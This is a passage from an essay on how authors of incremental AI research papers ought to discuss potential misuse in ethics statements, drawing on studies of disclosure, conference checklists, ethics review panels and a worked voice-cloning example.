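Bostrom catalogues such hazards but doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people take secrecy as a sign that the idea is valuable. His paper is therefore a reason to think about what to disclose, but it doesn't show that silence is usually safer.

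Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the method anyway, or if they cannot understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most can use the research but could not have produced it themselves. Defenders gain if the information is new to them, if an effective defence exists, and if they can spread it easily.

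Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. They think the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security. Voice fraud seems closer to the lock case, because no software update can teach everyone to recognise a copied voice.

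They add that a warning is redundant when there is only one, obvious way to misuse a technology. Together with Bostrom's warning, this makes a strong case for omission, because nobody needs to be told about an obvious misuse and describing a less obvious one may give misusers the idea.

The first half of that case leaves out what may be new about an old misuse. Many people know that software can copy a voice, but fewer know that ten seconds of speech is now enough. The authors will put that figure in their abstract anyway, because it is their main result. Adding that voice checks have become less reliable would give scammers very little, and a bank might find it useful.

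The second half is a good reason to be careful with details. Authors can name a kind of misuse without giving instructions, or they can privately warn the people able to prevent it. NeurIPS already expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. Private warnings work best when there is such an owner. They would do little for the people in deepfakes, because researchers who publish an image-generation paper cannot identify those people in advance.

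Authors can also limit what they release. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing basic results, detailed results, code, data, trained models or easy-to-use tools will help different groups. If the danger is serious, withholding the code will probably protect people more than leaving misuse out of the ethics statement.

Fear of informing misusers is also hard to reconcile with the "no new capability" argument. Authors who say misusers already have everything they need can't easily claim that a sentence about misuse would give them ideas. Both claims could be true if an older method were public but misusers had overlooked it. But then the whole paper would draw attention to the method, and its authors should worry about publishing the paper as well as about what the ethics statement says.

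Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar argument, that a paper adds only incrementally to the existing literature. They think researchers should set this aside when deciding whether to publish and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question addresses the problem of many small contributions that each look negligible to their authors. But they defend their proposal only briefly, and Glover doubted that such questions help when other people will go ahead regardless.

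They do count the chance that attackers would discover the method themselves. So they would consider evidence that scammers had already built a ten-second voice copier relevant, but not the fact that earlier papers came close.

### Can authors predict misuse?

Foreseeing how people will use AI research is notoriously difficult, according to Prunkl and colleagues, even for social scientists who specialise in it. Computer scientists usually have no training in this. An experiment by Owen and Goldberg suggests that scientists can do it poorly. They asked nanoscience researchers applying for a British grant to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects. Very few applicants discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as risks to laboratory safety.

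In interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had involved specialists from other disciplines.

A poor ethics statement can be worse than none. Prunkl and colleagues warn that readers may feel falsely secure if authors underestimate or omit a risk. Researchers may also come to resent the task or treat ethics as a formality. Organisers can't easily solve this with better instructions, because overly prescriptive guidance can produce boilerplate and too little guidance can produce poor statements.

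*Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is an example of a paper with an empty answer. It improves a type of image generator that can produce a picture in a single step, roughly halving the usual error score for one-step pictures from 10.60 to 5.27. The score measures how much generated pictures differ, as a group, from real ones. The work is very close to NeurIPS's own example of research with a direct path to misuse.

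In their NeurIPS checklist, Nguyen and colleagues answered "yes" to the question about societal impacts and referred readers to Section 8, the paper's conclusion, which covers only the method and its results. They also answered "yes" to the question about safeguards, explaining that they would release their code with licences. The added risk may well be small, since they trained the generator on a standard collection of labelled photographs and not to depict particular people, but they didn't explain this in either answer.

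The time authors spend on such answers also adds up. If each took two hours, the statements for NeurIPS 2020 would have taken authors about nine years of full-time work in total. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted the checklist that replaced the statement to place only a "minimal burden" on authors. For one paper, though, two hours is a tiny part of a project that may have taken several people months.

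Inexperience may not be the main obstacle. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 researchers from various areas of computer science. The researchers generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main barriers were the lack of a formal process and strategy, and an academic culture that rewards fast progress and publication. Twenty interviews can't show how common these barriers are. But if they are common, many authors have never seriously tried to predict misuse, and we don't know how well they would do.

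The "no new capability" argument is itself a prediction, so the difficulty of prediction also counts against it. Authors who can't tell how people will use their method can't be confident that misusers will gain nothing from it. They could honestly write that they don't know. Biggs and colleagues instead ruled out identification, a reassurance that could make readers feel falsely secure.

Misuse of incremental work should also be easier to predict than misuse of something entirely new, because people have had time to misuse the earlier versions. Anyone improving a face-swapping program now can read about how earlier ones were misused, whereas the developers of the first one had to imagine what others would do with it.

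Prunkl and colleagues don't think the challenges are insurmountable. They suggest measures such as example statements, access to ethics experts and prizes for good statements. They also say that conferences should keep such requirements only if the benefits outweigh the costs. The danger of boilerplate is a good reason not to require a discussion in every paper, but a much weaker reason to excuse a paper that presents a better face generator. The exemption for generic algorithms already removes many of the papers whose authors would have little to say.

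### Do authors change their research?

Even a well-informed warning may not change the research. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after reviewers raised ethical concerns about papers submitted to ICLR. The study uses ICLR because, unlike NeurIPS and ICML, it makes all submissions and reviews public.

The researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The researchers searched for later public versions of these papers, checked likely matches by hand and identified 446 resubmissions. They then compared each ethics concern with the corresponding parts of both versions.

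| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly changes in wording or discussion | 153 | 34% |
| Changes to both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly changes to procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly changes to methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors either did nothing visible about the concern or mainly changed how they wrote about it. In the other 17%, they made changes such as adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent, removing identifying information or restricting access to data.

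Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. Authors often responded at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

The researchers invited authors from all 25 papers to an interview, and three agreed. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers" and described revisions that mainly added tables and metrics. Another accepted several criticisms as "fair points" but saw review as an "editorial process". This author's team cut the part that reviewers objected to, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling. The third compared review to a "coin flip" and had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results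 essentially unchanged.

The 83% figure could make ethics flags look less or more effective than they are. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. They matched only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers with a later version, and nobody knows how many of the rest were abandoned. They also left out accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes before publication. But some of the 17% may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag. Some authors may also have been right to ignore a flag, since the study doesn't show how many flags were justified.

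The study also covers far more than misuse. Reviewers flagged papers for concerns such as privacy, discrimination and the treatment of research participants, and only four of the 25 papers the researchers examined closely raised concerns about harmful applications. The researchers also recognise that three interviews are too few to show what authors generally think.

For ethics statements, the study's most important limitation is that it measured success by whether flags changed the research, so an added discussion of harm did not count. But informing readers about harm is one of the main purposes of an ethics statement, so some of the 153 authors who mainly changed their wording may have done what a reader would want. The study doesn't show whether their readers learned anything or acted on it, and neither do the audits of ethics statements.

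If discussing misuse were only meant to change the research, these results would be a reason to drop the discussion in its present form. Nishi and colleagues instead recommend making the discussion harder to ignore. They want authors who resubmit a paper to tell the new conference confidentially about earlier ethics flags, and to say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. They also want reviewers whose expertise better matches the paper, and an ethics review early enough for authors to change their data collection and experiments.

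In a poster version of their study, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, Nanayakkara and colleagues also propose encouraging researchers to write impact statements early, to help them decide whether to change direction. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the NeurIPS checklist into the paper template partly so that authors would see it while they were still writing, though by then it is often too late to change the experiments.

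A formal early review of every project would create more work for authors and reviewers, and nobody has shown that it would change more research. Researchers doing incremental work can think through much of the potential misuse without one, because the method they plan to improve already exists. For example, a team that studies how scammers use current voice-cloning tools before building a better one still has time to develop a detector alongside it.

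## What should the authors of an incremental paper write?

Authors who think their work adds little misuse risk should say so and explain why, instead of using the "no new capability" argument to skip the discussion. Readers can then check the claim. Authors will usually have to narrow it. For example, the ten-second voice copier's developers can't truthfully write that it adds no risk, but they might be able to write that it adds little risk for people who already have hours of recorded speech online.

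### Five things to state

Readers need to know five things to judge such a claim. The list is shorter than the six-step framework for open-weight models because one paper's authors can't be expected to assess a whole field. The table shows what the voice copier's developers might write.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Which capability improves, and by how much | Our program needs ten seconds of speech instead of five minutes. Listeners rate the copies as equally natural. |
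| What misusers can already do, and as of when | As of December 2026, anyone can download a program that copies a voice from five minutes of speech. |
| Which barrier the work lowers, and for whom | Scammers can now imitate people who have only a short clip online. |
| What evidence supports "little added risk" | When five minutes of speech is available, the older program works just as well. We have no such evidence for people with only short clips. |
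| What the authors did about the remaining risk | We warned two banks that use voice checks. We are releasing the code, and nothing in it prevents fraud. |

Authors already have the figures for the improvement, since reviewers expect them in the results.

The date matters because a baseline goes out of date. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX tells authors not to assume that the ethical analysis of similar past work applies to their own, partly because technology and society change. Authors in a long line of work can also add an older baseline. If four papers in a row each cut a cost by 20%, the fourth paper can report a 20% saving over the third paper's method and a 59% saving over the method the first paper improved on.

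Happe and Cito recommend that a paper on an attack program discuss how better language models would change its analysis. Only two of the 54 papers they audited acknowledged that future models would make the program easier to abuse. One sentence would often be enough, such as "our program rarely succeeds with current open-weight models, but this may change."

The barrier to misuse is usually the hardest item to describe, because authors may not know what has been stopping misusers. They can look for reports of how people misused earlier versions, and if they find none, they can write that they don't know. A test showing that the older tool already does what a misuser needs would be good evidence of little added risk, as would a report that the main obstacle is something other than the tool.

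Finally, authors should say what they did about the remaining risk, even if they did nothing. USENIX required this for its 2026 conference, along with the reasons for doing the research and for publishing it. Happe and Cito propose that conferences ask what steps prevent the harm and "what residual harm is accepted". Authors may be uncomfortable admitting that they took no precautions, but a bank or a website that reads the admission will know it has to protect its own users.

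### The 2020 statement, rewritten

The following illustration shows how Biggs and colleagues could have covered all five points in about 120 words, fewer than they used in the original:

> Our method estimates a person's 3D body shape and pose from one photograph. Public programs such as SPIN (2019) already do this, but often fail when something hides part of the body. When our method makes a single guess, its average joint error is 3 mm lower than SPIN's in ordinary scenes. When we hid body parts artificially, its error was 7 to 11 mm lower than that of two comparison programs. Someone could use our method to analyse strangers in crowds. It does not reconstruct faces, but researchers have used 3D body data to recognise people by their walk, and we have not tested whether our output would help with this. We expect little added risk because the gains are modest, but we have no direct evidence.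 We have taken no precautions against misuse.

The accuracy figures come from the paper, and the last sentence assumes its authors took no precautions. Biggs and colleagues didn't report results for SPIN on the images with artificially hidden body parts, so the illustration uses two other programs they built for comparison. This is a limitation, because someone who wanted to analyse crowds in 2020 would probably have started with a public program like SPIN.

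The rewritten statement still contains the "no new capability" argument, that public programs already do the same thing and the added risk is probably small. But readers can see what the claim is based on, and a reader who knows about gait recognition could correct it. The rewrite omits the original list of eight beneficial applications, mainly to save space. Authors who want to include benefits should describe what the improvement adds to them, as they do for harms.

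### Two sentences for a generic optimiser

An optimiser is an algorithm that adjusts a neural network during training. NeurIPS doesn't expect authors of a generic one to discuss misuse, but authors who want to answer could write something like this (the figure is invented):

> In our tests, the optimiser reached the same accuracy with 10% less computing time than the standard method. This makes training slightly cheaper for everyone, including people who train harmful models, but we don't know of any misuse it would particularly help.

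This answer is adequate because the authors probably have nothing more specific to say. They give the size of the improvement, name the barrier it lowers and don't claim the risk is zero. A longer answer would have to speculate about how people might use every kind of neural network.

Two sentences would not be enough if the optimiser also let people fine-tune large image generators on a home computer. The authors could then say which misusers would benefit, namely people who make deepfakes and can't afford better hardware.

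### Review before the research starts

Authors can get help with these questions, and may benefit most from getting it early. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) argue in *ESR* that researchers should think about effects on society before they settle on their data, models and evaluation. They set up Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review for this purpose. Researchers applying for certain AI grants submit a statement, often about a page long, on the risks to society and what they will do about them. At least two academics from different fields read it, and the researchers don't receive the money until the review is complete.

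In its first year, the panel reviewed six large projects and 35 small ones. It asked the applicants for all of the large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41 projects. For 26 of the small projects, panel members raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned.

One team that wanted to build models to analyse satellite and similar images for sustainability work made an argument very close to "no new capability". The researchers recognised that authoritarian states could use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that the incremental risk was minor because those states could already collect the data to train their own models. The panel replied that the team was assuming that misusers would find other datasets more attractive. It suggested that the team gather data on how people in each area were currently surveyed and what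 the project might change. The panel did not require a response, so its questions did not hold up the project.

Bernstein and colleagues say that early applicants commonly named a possible harm and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore began to require a second part, in which applicants explain how they will reduce the harm.

The leaders of 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. Among those whom the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67%. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those not asked to respond would do so only if required. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change to their project, and one of them was considering a new research question focused on privacy. Six others expected the review to influence projects that had barely begun.

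These results are encouraging but weak. The researchers were judging their own behaviour, a third of the project leaders didn't answer the survey, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied for the grant partly because of the review. The survey also covered every kind of ethical concern, so it doesn't show how often the review improved a discussion of misuse.

Stanford has kept the review. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on five years of experience with it to argue that the US National Science Foundation should promote similar reflection among its applicants. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* also included the review's recommendations among the selection criteria.

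### A template for industry researchers

Researchers without access to such a panel could use a template. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, developed one with 25 industry researchers and 16 experts. Their first version covered the intended uses of the research, the people it might affect, its good and bad effects, and ways to reduce the harm. They revised it after trying it out with participants.

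The interviews show why some researchers might need such prompts. One, who worked on making graphics and 3D modelling more efficient, saw no reason to consider effects on society because other researchers, not customers, would use the results. A computational biologist could think of only one misuse, biological weapons, and believed the government would notice anyone building them. While working through the template, the biologist identified ways people could accidentally misuse the research and agreed these were worth discussing. This is some evidence that prompts help, although accidental misuse is a different problem from deliberate harm.

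A template may not help researchers who foresee misuse but are reluctant to raise it. One junior researcher working on face swapping had thought about misuse, especially by people under 18, but never mentioned it, saying "I don't want to be a buzz killer when my manager is very excited". This researcher needed a manager who would welcome the concern, and more guidance on predicting misuse would not have helped much.

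Deng and colleagues tested the template by having 15 research interns at a large technology company use it for a week on their current projects. They did not analyse what the interns wrote, because this would have revealed unpublished research, so the study can't show whether the template led to accurate predictions. They had wanted full-time researchers, but many hesitated to commit the time or feared that somebody would steal their ideas. This suggests that a template has to be short if busy researchers will use it voluntarily.

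### When a statement is compulsory

A conference can instead reject papers that don't have an ethics section. USENIX Security made these sections mandatory for 2025. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected more than 20% of first-round submissions, mainly because they lacked the section. Many authors didn't expect the rule, so the rejections are better evidence of how well authors knew the rule than of how ethical their research was.

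Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, several of whom warned that too much regulation could encourage mere compliance. Authors might, for example, have a language model write the ethics section without thinking about the issues themselves. Asking for specific facts helps guard against this. A language model can easily write that a method "may have dual-use implications", but the authors have to supply the comparison with earlier tools and say what precautions they took.

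Happe and Cito's audit gives a little evidence that papers that recognise misuse also offer more useful advice. Among papers that recognised dual use, 52% offered defenders at least generic advice or another countermeasure, compared with 9% of those that didn't. The difference in concrete countermeasures (23% against 4%) could easily be due to chance. Authors who care about misuse may be more likely both to discuss it and to advise defenders, so requiring a discussion might not produce the same advice.

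For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages authors to include one. It expects papers that use established research approaches to need only limited analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to save substantial effort for "new and/or substantive risk of harm". The "and/or" means that a substantial risk deserves attention even if it isn't new, so incremental work isn't automatically exempt.

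### What can a reviewer ask?

A reviewer who reads an unsupported "no new capability" claim can compare it with what the authors say elsewhere in the paper. For the original body-reconstruction paper, a reviewer could have written:

> You say that earlier methods often fail in crowds and that yours addresses this. Who might have wanted to analyse people in crowds but couldn't? Why wouldn't your method help them?

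The authors made the claim about misuse, so the reviewer doesn't have to show that misuse is likely. The authors could answer that the older tool is already good enough for any misuse they can think of, or that another obstacle remains, and give their evidence. They could also admit that they don't know and change "unlikely to facilitate misuse" to "we don't know whether this would help misusers". Any of these would improve the statement without a new experiment, and it would be unreasonable to demand a user trial with thousands of participants to support one sentence.

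A reviewer could also challenge the rewritten statement's description of the gains as modest, which is true only of a single guess. On the harder version of the 3DPW test, with body parts artificially hidden, the average error fell from 150 millimetres with one guess to 108 for the closest of 25. Someone with several frames of video might be able to work out which guess was closest.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) notes that ordinary reviewers may lack the qualifications or time for some kinds of ethics review. A separate committee can have more expertise, but it sees only papers somebody flags. But questions like those above mostly require knowledge of the method and its predecessors, which ordinary reviewers are supposed to have.

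### How much effort is reasonable?

The effort should depend on how serious the possible harm is and how directly the paper could lead to it, not on how original the method is. For the optimiser, a few minutes is plenty. For a small paper on body reconstruction or voice copying, an hour may be enough to search for past misuse of similar tools, pick out the relevant results and write a paragraph. One engineer in the Stanford study described a team setting aside two hours to think of "bad ways of using this technology".

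If an improvement removes the main barrier to a serious harm, the authors should do more, even if the technical change is tiny. They could talk to people who deal with that kind of misuse, such as a bank's fraud team, and decide what to release before they write the statement.

Statements for later papers in the same series should take less time to write. Authors can reuse most of an earlier statement if they update the figures and the date, and check whether anyone has misused the previous version since.
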